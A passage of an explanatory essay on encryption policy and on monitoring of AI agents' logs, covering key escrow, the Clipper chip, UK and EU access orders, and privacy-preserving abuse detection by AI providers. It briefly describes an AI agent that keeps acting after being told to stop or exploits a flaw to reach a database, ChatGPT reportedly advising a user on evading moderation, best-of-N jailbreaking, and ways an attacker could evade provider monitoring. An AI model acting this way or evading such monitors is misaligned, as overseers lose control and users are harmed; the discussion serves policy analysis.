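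By early September, victims' families, witnesses and school staff had brought or announced 37 lawsuits in California. The province of British Columbia filed its own lawsuit on September 21. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province alleges OpenAI's reviewers had recommended a police referral and the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this allegation. The province had also asked OpenAI for the chat history without success.

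OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. It also tried to keep the conversations sealed, citing the police investigation, the Stored Communications Act and the province's privacy law. Judge Corley rejected the sealing request in her December 3 order (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that neither the police nor any government body in the province had asked for secrecy. Corley allowed redactions for weapons instructions and some identifying details. The parties still have to argue over what to redact from the complete logs.

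OpenAI's motion to dismiss, made public on December 7, denies that the company had the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist. That duty comes from US cases, beginning in California in the 1970s, that require a therapist to take reasonable steps when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also argues that the plaintiffs quote the logs selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers do not rule out harmful answers to other prompts, and Mother Jones magazine reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on avoiding OpenAI's moderation.

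If OpenAI had been unable to read her prompts, the refusals would still have happened, because the model produces them itself. The June 2025 review, the ban and the discussion about the police would not have happened unless an automated check inside the sealed system had raised an alarm. Afterwards, the families would have depended on whatever remained on her devices.

An investigator would say that the review gave OpenAI a real chance to prevent the killings eight months before they happened, and that it was possible only because OpenAI could read the content. The province claims in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented them. A user would reply that the killings happened even though OpenAI could read everything. The company made a decision the province considers wrong, and the user it banned opened another account.

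The user's reply shows that access to content is not enough to prevent an attack. Access can still matter, because without it no one at OpenAI would have had a decision to make. It is unknown whether a call would have changed anything, and a court may never be able to establish it. The investigator's case is still much stronger here than in the copyright dispute, because no count or sample could have replaced reading this person's words.

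### A duty to warn the police

Some of the plaintiffs want the law to require such a call. British Columbia has asked the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, has also called for national safeguards for AI (Omid, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*, 2026). A court could create a duty without a new statute by ruling that OpenAI's silence was negligent. OpenAI is resisting a similar claim over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

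The effect on private agents would depend on what triggers the duty. Lawmakers could copy the child abuse rule and require a report only when a provider learns of a threat. Private inference would then remain legal, but a company could avoid the duty by making sure it never learned of any threats. If the law instead required providers to look for threats, a provider that cannot read prompts would need automated scanning inside the sealed system to offer the service.

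Lawmakers would also have to set a threshold for reporting users to the police. OpenAI's current policy lets it contact the police when its reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A lower threshold would catch more real plans, but also many more people who write crime novels or vent their anger. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of them are planning an attack, and reviewers mistake one harmless user in 100,000 for a threat. The reviewers would report about 1,000 innocent people and at most ten dangerous ones. The police would have to visit all of them or choose which ones to visit. Some of the innocent people would be in a mental health crisis and might stop asking for help.

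Every report also requires somebody to read private text first. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that people at outside companies read millions of conversations without the users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

An agent's log may include text about people who never used the service. If the clinic's provider reported a nurse's odd requests for painkillers, its evidence could include the files of every patient whose prescription the agent had checked that morning. A duty to report an agent's user would therefore need a rule about how much of the log the provider gives the police.

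## Decryption keys held for investigators

A court order for an agent's records achieves little if nobody bound by the order can decrypt them. Some governments therefore want companies to build in exceptional access, a way for authorities to read encrypted data without the user's help. Levy and Robinson (2018), in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, define it slightly more narrowly, as government-authorised access to a particular user's data with the service provider's help. They call it exceptional because it should be rare and leave almost all users unaffected. Both were technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which would itself use the power they were arguing for.

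### The case for access

The case for holding decryption keys for investigators starts from the ordinary search warrant. A judge can let the police search a suspect's home, car or post, and a UK government spokesperson argues that the online world is no different, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. But a warrant doesn't guarantee that the police will find evidence, since a suspect may have burned the letters. Levy and Robinson accept that the same is true of data, and write that investigators can't expect "100 percent access 100 percent of the time". They do object when a company knowingly removes access that helps the police without giving its customers any real benefit.

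Proponents argue that encryption defeats too many warrants. The European Commission says around 70 percent of popular chat platforms use end-to-end encryption, and cites a finding by Europol, the EU's police agency, that criminals increasingly use such apps. Neither the percentage nor the finding shows how many investigations encryption has stopped. In 1992 an FBI unit predicted that within three years no more than 40 percent of wiretaps would be intelligible. That did not happen, and the police had better surveillance tools in 2015 than in 1992, according to *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Neumann and 14 other computer scientists and security experts. That comparison is now out of date too, because WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of a billion users in 2016.

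The alternatives to giving investigators access also have drawbacks. The police can hack a suspect's phone, but this requires the government to keep a stock of software flaws that it has not reported to the manufacturers. Those flaws leave everyone else's phone vulnerable, and criminals can find them too. This is probably the best point in Levy and Robinson's essay. A critic could answer that hacking is slow and expensive, which limits how many people a government can watch.

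The case for having a key also depends on whether engineers can build access to a few users' data without endangering everyone else's. Levy and Robinson call the simplest design, a single government key that opens any user's data, "catastrophically dumb". They want a human at the company to take part in every request, which limits how often anyone can use the access. They also want outside experts to review each design, and some form of public audit to show how often governments use the access.

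### The Clipper chip

The US government tried to build such a system, which engineers call key escrow, in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls. Matt Blaze's retrospective, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how it worked. Two chips agreed on a session key for the call. Before they could communicate, they exchanged a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which contained a copy of the session key encrypted under another key, unique to the chip. Two government agencies each held half of a copy of every chip's unique key. With a warrant, the police could obtain both halves, decrypt the session key and listen to the call.

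Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that users could keep the encryption while disabling investigators' access. The receiving chip tested a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) only with a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random LEAFs until one passed. The call then went ahead, but anyone who used the escrowed keys on that LEAF got nonsense.

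The flaw hurt investigators but not users, whose calls stayed secret. It was most useful to the people with the strongest reason to avoid a wiretap. The government eventually gave up on Clipper, which few people had bought.

An escrow system for agent logs could fail in the same way. A deployer planning a crime could fill the field for the spare key with random numbers, and nobody would notice until an investigator tried to open the log. To prevent this, the provider's software would have to block each run until it had verified that the field contained the right key.

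### Spare keys as targets

Neumann and colleagues accept that the police may carry out lawful surveillance. They object to what a general duty to provide access would do to the security of everyone's systems, for three reasons:

- Many systems now delete each decryption key right after use, a practice called forward secrecy, so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last month's messages. Exceptional access would force engineers to keep keys that they have learned to destroy.
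- Every new feature can interact with the others and create a flaw. The police would use this one in secret, which makes it harder to test.
- Whoever holds the spare keys becomes a target for thieves. Engineers normally protect very valuable keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several people, but the police want access too quickly for that.

Their best example of such a target is Google's database of accounts under US government surveillance. Chinese hackers broke into it, presumably to learn which Chinese spies the US had found.

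A larger case followed in 2024. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, broke into several American phone and internet companies. A 1994 law requires these companies to be able to carry out wiretaps, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers had reached the companies' wiretap systems. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the group had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that the companies had collected under court orders. US officials later advised people to use encrypted messaging.

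The Salt Typhoon intrusions support the worry that a store of decryption keys would attract spies. Regulated phone companies with decades of experience could not keep foreign spies away from a system built for the police, and keys to encrypted data would be more useful to a spy than a list of wiretaps. The intrusions are only indirect evidence about key escrow, however, because the companies could already hear the calls without a spare key. The hackers also took a great deal of data unrelated to wiretaps.

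### The ghost user

Levy and Robinson suggested a way for investigators to read messages without spare keys. A messaging company usually controls the directory that tells each app which devices belong to which person. It could add an investigator's device to a suspect's chat without the app showing the usual notice that somebody had joined. Every message would remain end-to-end encrypted, but the investigator's device would also be able to decrypt it. They compare this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to phone lines.

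Critics called the extra participant a ghost. The *Coalition Letter to GCHQ on Ghost Proposal* (2019) welcomes the six principles in the essay but argues that the ghost would violate several of them. Civil society groups, seven technology companies and trade associations, and 17 individual experts signed it. The coalition explained on Lawfare, the website that had published the GCHQ essay, that the company would have to suppress its normal notifications so that users did not know who was reading.

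The critics have the stronger argument. Encryption protects a message from outsiders only if the sender knows whom the app is encrypting it for, and if an app hides participants on request, none of its users can know that. Users already had to trust the company's directory in 2018, as Levy and Robinson could reply, but WhatsApp and Apple have since added public records of users' keys, which make a secret addition easier to detect. A government that wanted a ghost today would have to ask the companies to weaken that protection.

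A ghost would be easier to add to an agent than to a chat. The agent software could send investigators a copy of each step, with no human participant's notifications to suppress. But a ghost would capture only what happens after it joins, so it would not help an investigator find out how last month's order for 5 mg tablets became one for 10 mg.

### The UK's notices to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the UK government can give a company a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The company is not allowed to tell anyone about the notice.

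The dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service. Apple normally keeps the keys to iCloud data in its own data centres, so it can decrypt a suspect's files when a court orders it to. When a user turns the setting on, the keys to most of their data exist only on their devices, so Apple can't decrypt that data.

In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that the UK had ordered Apple to maintain access to the data of iCloud users anywhere in the world, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. A few weeks later Apple stopped offering its Advanced Data Protection setting to new users in the UK. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, warned that the order could undermine Americans' privacy (Computer Weekly, *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*). In October 2025 the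 Financial Times reported that the UK had withdrawn the order and issued a second one, aimed at British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal then dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed. Apple has since brought a second challenge, which the British civil rights group Liberty (2026) announced in August.

For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases, rejected that position and confirmed that Apple had received one. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice, so official confirmation would tell hostile actors little they did not already know. The tribunal is due to hear arguments in the first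 half of 2027 on whether the notice is lawful, including whether the Act lets the government regulate which security features a company may offer.

The government's spokesperson says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has had for years. That is a fair description for accounts with the normal setting. But for accounts with Advanced Data Protection, Apple would have to hold keys that it designed the feature to keep out of its hands. In practice, the duty removed a product from the market, which did not require a spare key to exist. If the tribunal upholds the power, the UK might try to use it against a company that sells private inference there.

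The first notice also illustrates the problem of jurisdiction, which Neumann and colleagues thought might be the greatest obstacle to exceptional access. They asked whether a British developer whose app has users in China would have to give the Chinese police access too. Once a company has built a way to give one government access, it has a weaker excuse for refusing others. Levy and Robinson suggest that the countries whose laws govern the companies should set minimum standards and decide which foreign requests qualify. That would help only if the other countries accepted those decisions.

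### The EU's plans

The European Commission published a roadmap on police access to data in June 2025. A group of experts is to write a separate technology roadmap that identifies ways for the police to read encrypted data without harming cybersecurity or fundamental rights. The Commission also plans to fund new decryption tools for Europol. The Commission's roadmap does not propose a law requiring companies to break encryption, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access*.

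The technology roadmap was due in the second quarter of 2026, but the Commission had apparently not published it by early December. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, reports that a colleague described it as a plan for a square that is also round. That is a little unfair, because Neumann and colleagues themselves asked governments to present concrete technical requirements that outsiders could test, and the experts may still produce some. So far, the Commission has promised to find safe solutions but has not shown that any exist.

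### How an agent's log differs from a chat

These disputes concern people's phones and conversations. Some of the objections are weaker when the encrypted data is a company's record of what its software did.

A company's ordering agent has no privacy interest of its own. If its log contained only stock levels, prices and orders, opening it might reveal trade secrets but would hardly intrude on anyone. But the clinic's log also contains patient files, and the patients' interest in privacy is no weaker because software read the files. A personal agent, like the one that planned the business dinner, keeps a log about as intimate as a diary, so the objections to reading someone's messages apply fully to reading the log.

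Employers already hold keys to work records. IT departments routinely keep recovery keys for staff laptops, and the clinic can read its own log. If the clinic encrypts the log and keeps the key, investigators can take their warrant to the clinic, and nobody has to build exceptional access. Investigators need a second key only if the clinic refuses to comply, has lost its own key or is the suspect.

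A second key is least dependable when the deployer is a determined criminal. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign would have filled the field with junk, as Blaze did, or used a model without escrow. An escrowed key is more likely to work against an ordinary business that signs up for a normal service and only later has something to hide. That benefit is real, but much smaller than governments usually claim when they talk about terrorists.

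Losing forward secrecy is also less of an objection for stored logs than for messages. A messaging app can delete its keys after use because the recipient has already read the message, but a log exists to be read later, so somebody has to keep a key anyway. Speed matters less too. Live wiretaps lose their value within hours, but AISI took more than two months to explain its July incident. Someone investigating the clinic's order could wait a few days while several people fetched their parts of a key from a safe.

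Experts on encryption policy disagree about whether it is easier to give investigators access to stored data than to messages in transit. A working group of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, concluded in 2019 that a debate about data on locked phones would be more productive than one about messages in transit. Levy and Robinson thought a seized phone might be the harder case, because the manufacturer usually plays no part in encrypting it and the phone's hardware may limit what anyone can change. An agent's log doesn't have this problem, because the people who design the logging software can decide from the start who will hold its keys.

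Decrypting an agent's log can expose more unrelated people than wiretapping a chat, which collects the conversations of one suspect and the people who contact that suspect. Suppose the clinic's agent reads 30 patient files for each order and places 250 orders a year. If a single key covered the whole year, an investigator of one order could see the results of 7,500 file readings. With a separate key for each run, the investigator would see 30. A complaint about one patient requires only one of those, so the software should also encrypt each patient's data separately within the run, if it can.

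### Splitting a key among several holders

Offline storage and split keys are realistic for logs, though Neumann and colleagues considered them impractical for live wiretaps. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published what is now the usual method for splitting a key. It divides a secret into shares. Anyone with a chosen number of shares, called the threshold, can recover the secret, while fewer shares reveal nothing about it.

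Suppose the secret key is the number 7, and the clinic, a patients' association and a court office each hold a share. Any two of them should be able to recover the key. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts.

1. The software picks a random number, here 4, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 4x. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0.
2. The clinic receives f(1) = 11, which leaves a remainder of 0. The patients' association receives f(2) = 15, which leaves 4. The court office receives f(3) = 19, which leaves 8. The software then erases the secret and the line.
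3. The clinic and the association can combine their shares. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the value rises from 0 to 4, so the slope is 4. One step back from x = 1, the value at x = 0 is 0 − 4 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11.
4. The association and the court office get the same answer. The value rises from 4 to 8, so the slope is again 4, and two steps back from x = 2 give 4 − 8 = −4, or 7.
5. For the clinic and the court office, the value rises by 8 over two steps. The slope is 4, and the secret is again 0 − 4, or 7.

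The association can learn nothing about the secret from its one share, however fast its computers are. It knows only that the line passes through 4 at x = 2, and for every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope fits. If the secret were 3, for example, the slope would be 6, since 3 + 12 = 15 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Real keys work the same way with numbers of nearly 80 digits.

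Splitting the key protects against one thief or one corrupt official. It also protects against loss, because if the court office burns down, the other two holders can still recover the key. If the clinic is under suspicion, the association and the court office can open its log without its help.

In this simple version, anyone who combines two shares gets the whole key and could keep a copy that opens every other log it protects. Threshold decryption avoids this. The agent software encrypts each run with a separate key, then encrypts that key so that only the holders can recover it. To open one run, two holders each perform part of the calculation with their shares and send the results to the investigator. Combining the results produces that run's key without anyone reassembling the master key.

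The holders' public key also has to withstand attack for as long as anyone has a copy of the encrypted log. Martin (2026) notes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that some encrypted data collected by attackers today could still do damage if they decrypted it in ten years. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) links the warning to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. Shamir's method would survive any such discovery, but the public-key encryption around it might not. If that encryption were broken, a thief who had copied the clinic's log now could open it without any shares, even if the holders had destroyed theirs.

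### Making every opening countable

Two holders who collude can open a log in secret. Some cryptographers have tried to make secret openings visible or impossible.

In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues designed a public record for surveillance orders that US courts keep sealed. When a judge issues an order, the court posts a commitment to it, in effect a hash with a secret random value mixed in, so the order stays hidden but the court can't replace it later. The police post a commitment to the request they send to a company, with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the request stays within the order and reveals nothing else about either. The company then posts a commitment to its answer.

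Anyone can count the entries. For more detail, the courts can use secure multiparty computation, which lets them add up their figures without showing them to each other. They could publish, for example, how many orders concerned drug crimes without identifying any of the cases. The system depends on companies refusing every request that isn't in the record, because the cryptography can't stop a company and the police from agreeing to skip the record.

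Matthew Green, one of the 15 experts behind *Keys Under Doormats*, tried to close this gap with Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer in 2021. In their design, each encrypted message carries an additional ciphertext for the police. The police can open it only if a warrant for that user was already on the public record when the app encrypted the message. Otherwise, the ciphertext contains nothing they could recover, even with every key in the system.

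That version works with fairly standard cryptography, but it covers only messages sent after the warrant. Investigators studying an agent's log nearly always need earlier messages, because the clinic opens its box of tablets long after the order was placed. Green and his colleagues also describe a version for older data, which relies on extractable witness encryption. This encrypts a text so that only someone with proof of a certain fact can open it. Here, the fact is that a valid warrant is on the record. They knew of no practical way to build this.

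A weaker design is practical for logs. Each key holder's software could refuse to do its part of a decryption until it finds an entry for that run on a public record. Two of the three holders could still decrypt a log secretly if they broke this rule together, but one could not do so alone. This design therefore relies on trust in the holders, whereas the 2021 design relies on mathematics.

| Objection | With a split key | With a public record of openings |
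|---|---|---|
| Thieves will steal the spare key | They need two shares, from two places | No extra protection against thieves who have two shares |
| Insiders will read logs in secret | Two have to collude | Outsiders see every opening that follows the rules |
| The deployer can put junk in the key field | No help | No help, though a similar proof could show at the start of a run that the field is sound |
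| More complexity means more flaws | Somewhat worse | Worse again |
| Other governments will demand the same access | Holders in several countries can refuse | The public may notice a rise in openings |
| One opening exposes many people | No help without a separate key for each run | The count can include how many people's data each opening covered |

A count of openings also can't show whether each one was justified, because even a court that approved every request would leave an orderly record. Some people object to exceptional access even if no key ever leaks, because they don't want the state to have a guaranteed way to read what they write, and better cryptography doesn't address that objection. The objection is weak for the clinic's orders, since courts can already make a business produce its records, but it is as strong for a personal agent as it is for private messages.

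Governments would also have to accept a public count of how often the system is used. Levy and Robinson wrote in 2018 that technology could show the public this number without harming investigations. In 2025, their government argued in court that confirming even one notice to one company would damage national security. The tribunal's ruling makes it harder to use that argument against publishing a total, although the judges agreed that the notice's content should stay secret.

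## Automated monitoring that hides content from staff

Splitting a decryption key limits who can open an agent's log, but a person still reads it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began offering business customers an alternative that allows the provider's software to read everything but bars the provider's employees from reading any of it. The software looks for signs of serious misuse and sends a short alert when it finds them.

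This would prevent curious employees at the provider from looking through the clinic's patient files, but the clinic would have to trust detection software that it can't inspect. Security researchers debated a similar tradeoff five years earlier, when Apple proposed automated detection for photos.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

On August 5, 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would look for known child sexual abuse images among photos on their way to iCloud. This was client-side scanning, because the comparison took place on the phone. It was meant to work like this:

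1. Child protection organisations supplied hashes of known abuse images. Apple used a perceptual hash, which, unlike an ordinary one, usually stays the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture.
2. The phone compared each photo's hash with a disguised copy of the list. The cryptography kept the phone and its owner from learning which photos matched.
3. The phone attached an encrypted voucher to each photo, with a small copy of the picture inside. Each match gave Apple one share of a key, split by Shamir's method.
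4. After about 30 matches from one account, Apple had enough shares to open the matching vouchers. An employee would then look at the small copies and decide whether to report the account.

Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Its staff could learn nothing from an account's vouchers below the threshold.

Fourteen security researchers, most of whom had also worked on *Keys Under Doormats*, objected that October in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. Their most important objection was that a phone only compares numbers, so if the list changed, the same software would search just as well for a banned cartoon or a protest leaflet, and the phone's owner couldn't tell. They also objected that the scan would search everyone's photos without suspicion or a warrant. And it might not catch offenders, who can alter an image until its hash no longer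 matches, while a prankster can craft a harmless picture that does match. In August, developers had already extracted the hash function from Apple's software and made different images with the same hash.

Apple said it would add a hash to the list only if at least two organisations in different countries had supplied it, and it promised to refuse government requests to add anything else. Levy and Robinson, the GCHQ directors who had proposed the ghost user, wrote in 2022 that they saw no reason why such scanning could not work safely in many situations. But Apple had paused the plan in September 2021, and it abandoned it in December 2022. In August 2023 the company explained that scanning for one type of content opens the door to bulk surveillance, which was similar to what its critics had argued.

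In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to search for child abuse material. Opponents call the proposal "chat control". The European Parliament decided in November 2023 that end-to-end encrypted messages should be exempt. EU governments didn't agree on a position until November 2025, when they settled on a version that lets companies scan voluntarily. So neither the Parliament nor the governments wanted compulsory scanning of encrypted messages when they began negotiating a final text.

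Some of these objections are weaker for a business that uses a hosted model, though the objection about the list is just as strong. Apple's plan would have added a search to a device that had none, whereas the clinic already sends its provider plaintext, which the provider's classifiers scan. Removing the human readers is an improvement for the clinic.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, along with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced the policy that started the 2026 dispute. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires all prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days for these models, later versions and any future model of similar ability. Customers with zero data retention could keep that setting for older models, but requests to Fable 5 from organisations without retention returned an error. The company had been preparing a change for months. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*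 records that by April 2 staff had finished an internal report on how a new retention policy could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic gave two kinds of example to explain why it needed to compare requests. The first was "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The second was large campaigns of espionage or extortion, whose individual steps may look harmless. These campaigns are the better reason for keeping text, since a provider could catch a best-of-N attack by counting how many requests from each account its filters block.

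Anthropic also prevented employees from opening the retained text by default. If the automated systems flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look at it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. The company deleted everything else after 30 days unless the law required otherwise.

That was not enough for many banks, hospitals and law firms. Some must follow rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material, and those rules don't allow a reviewer at Anthropic to see it. Adding a company that stores their data can also mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts.

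### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's revision

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the system with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's announcement made the same comparison without naming Anthropic.

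Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was about to soften the rule. The company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

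A public beta followed in November, Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23 in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the interim arrangement ends on December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Amazon will then retain the traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks.

The two companies' offers were more alike than the August publicity suggested. OpenAI's developer documentation, which now refers customers to a technical white paper, describes two versions of its system. In one, the customer keeps zero data retention but must set up its own storage for the content. In the other, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs that its staff may not review unless the law requires it. OpenAI reserves the right to move particular customers to the second version for particular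 models, after telling them in writing.

In both companies' designs, somebody has to store the text. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data* notes that Anthropic's customers must still keep data for the monitoring software to read. "Zero data retention" used to mean that the provider deleted its copy after each request, but under these designs it means that the copy stays in the customer's cloud account, where the provider's software can read it and a thief might find it.

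### What each design reveals, and to whom

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | At Anthropic, or at the cloud company that sells access | In the customer's storage, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic, unless the customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
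| What the software reads | 30 days of prompts and answers | Related requests, compared over time | A rolling window of traffic |
| What an alert reveals to the provider's staff | Approved reviewers can open the flagged text | Category and severity | No prompts or answers |
| Who investigates | The approved reviewers | The customer, who gets the full alert | The customer's own staff |

The last column assumes that a customer has turned on three separate options: storage in its own account, its own encryption keys and fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for them, though the customer pays its cloud company for the storage.

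Anthropic's system issues each alert as a "Safety Case". Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that security teams can fetch these cases from their own cloud storage or feed them into their existing software for tracking security events. A case contains neither prompts nor answers, so the security team has to find the matching text in its own records. OpenAI also leaves investigation to the customer. A customer who thinks an alert is wrong can appeal, and can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

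Holding the encryption keys gives a customer only limited protection, because monitoring software cannot search ciphertext for an attack and needs access to the plaintext in some form. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes the arrangement for stored data in general. The customer creates a key in its own cloud account, Anthropic uses that key, and the customer can check each use or withdraw access. The clinic could therefore see how often the provider's software had opened its files, and could stop it, but couldn't see what the software had done with the text. An engineer who can change the program could make it copy the text elsewhere, unless something like remote attestation reveals the change.

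Both schemes leave out consumers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's scheme covers approved business customers but not consumer ChatGPT accounts. Anthropic's consumer plans also remain under ordinary retention. A person who tells a chatbot about an illness therefore has weaker protection against the provider's staff reading it than a bank has for its own data. Even for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse material, and a person reviews them before OpenAI reports them.

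The exceptions to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards matter more for agents, because Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes several features that agents use. Anthropic's hosted agent service will not run under the arrangement at all. The Files API, the code execution tool and the MCP connector, through which Anthropic's servers contact a customer's tools directly, are also excluded, but in most cases developers can still use them. The data then follows Anthropic's usual retention rules. If the clinic's developer connected the patient-file system through the MCP connector to save time, the clinic would lose the protection for that data and see no error message.

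Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention, but its documentation is also unclear on whether this applies to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has reached the customer's storage, but a hospital would want that commitment in its contract.

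### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending alerts to the customer works well unless the customer is the attacker. If the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had received a notice that its activity looked suspicious, it would have learned which of its methods to change.

As described, OpenAI's design handles this somewhat better, because OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to suspend an account. Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". It doesn't describe what Anthropic learns or when Anthropic would cut off a customer's access.

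Both companies rely heavily on approving customers before they join. That should keep out most criminals, but a patient intelligence service can set up a respectable company or buy one. An attacker who controls the storage can also delete the text or withdraw the key before the software has compared enough sessions. The provider could keep a hash of each stored record and refuse further requests when a record goes missing, which would reveal the deletion but not what was deleted.

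A provider that suspended a customer would have trouble explaining why, because its staff would know only that the software had reported, for example, a severe cyber risk. An innocent customer could prove its innocence by sharing the text, though medical or legal confidentiality might prevent this. A guilty customer could refuse and open an account with another provider. The police would have to seek the full record from the suspect.

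### Stolen credentials and misbehaving agents

The new designs work better when a thief uses a customer's credentials, because the customer is then the victim, has good reason to investigate and holds the full text. Anthropic cites stolen credentials as one of its reasons for monitoring, since each request comes from a legitimate account and only the change in behaviour looks odd. Pogorelec mentions an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an agent targeted roughly 50 organisations, passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

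Such a thief may also have access to the customer's cloud account, and could then read the alerts and delete the evidence. Sending alerts to a separate system with separate passwords would make this harder.

Monitoring can also miss an attacker who works across several companies. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and keeps all the data. If an intruder does half the work through Amazon and half through Google, each company has only half the pattern. The data on those services was already separate under the 30-day rule, so the new design didn't create this gap, but keeping data in each customer's own account could make it harder to close.

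The companies also want to catch agents that misbehave when no criminal is involved. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop, and Anthropic's is an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into a database. Most customers would welcome such a warning, but the software looks for serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a tablet order with the wrong strength is not that kind of danger. The clinic would have a stored copy of the run, which might still help its manager indirectly if the box were opened before the copy expired.

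The provider is the party that can repair the model, but it learns the least under this kind of monitoring. Suppose that, after an update, agents at 40 companies start ignoring instructions to stop. The provider might notice from each alert's category and severity that something had gone wrong, but its researchers would need transcripts to find out why. AISI could explain its July incident only because it could replay the model's run with changes. The provider would have to ask the 40 companies for their text, and some would refuse. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such designs, lists incidents and appeals among their unsolved difficulties in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

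### Who controls the detection rules

The remaining problem is that the provider writes the detection rules and can change them without the customer noticing. Researchers who opposed Apple's plan raised a similar concern.

A short alert limits how much text can leak. An alert that gives one of 16 categories and one of 4 severity levels has 64 possible values, or 6 bits of information, which is far too little to carry a patient's file. But one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question chosen in advance. If an engineer secretly added a rule to flag any account that discusses a certain merger, a single alert would reveal that a bank was working on it, even though no employee had read the bank's prompts.

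A government could want such a rule too. The UK's notice to Apple shows that an order to change a product can stay officially secret for almost two years. Adding a rule that flags discussion of a banned political group would be much easier in a service whose monitoring software already reads everything than in one with no such software. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, therefore includes abuse monitoring among the things users of private inference still have to trust.

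Customers are partly protected because they receive alerts about their own traffic. A bank that got an alert about a merger would ask why. But this works only if the software reports every alert to the customer, including any it sends to someone else, and the customer also has to trust that it does.

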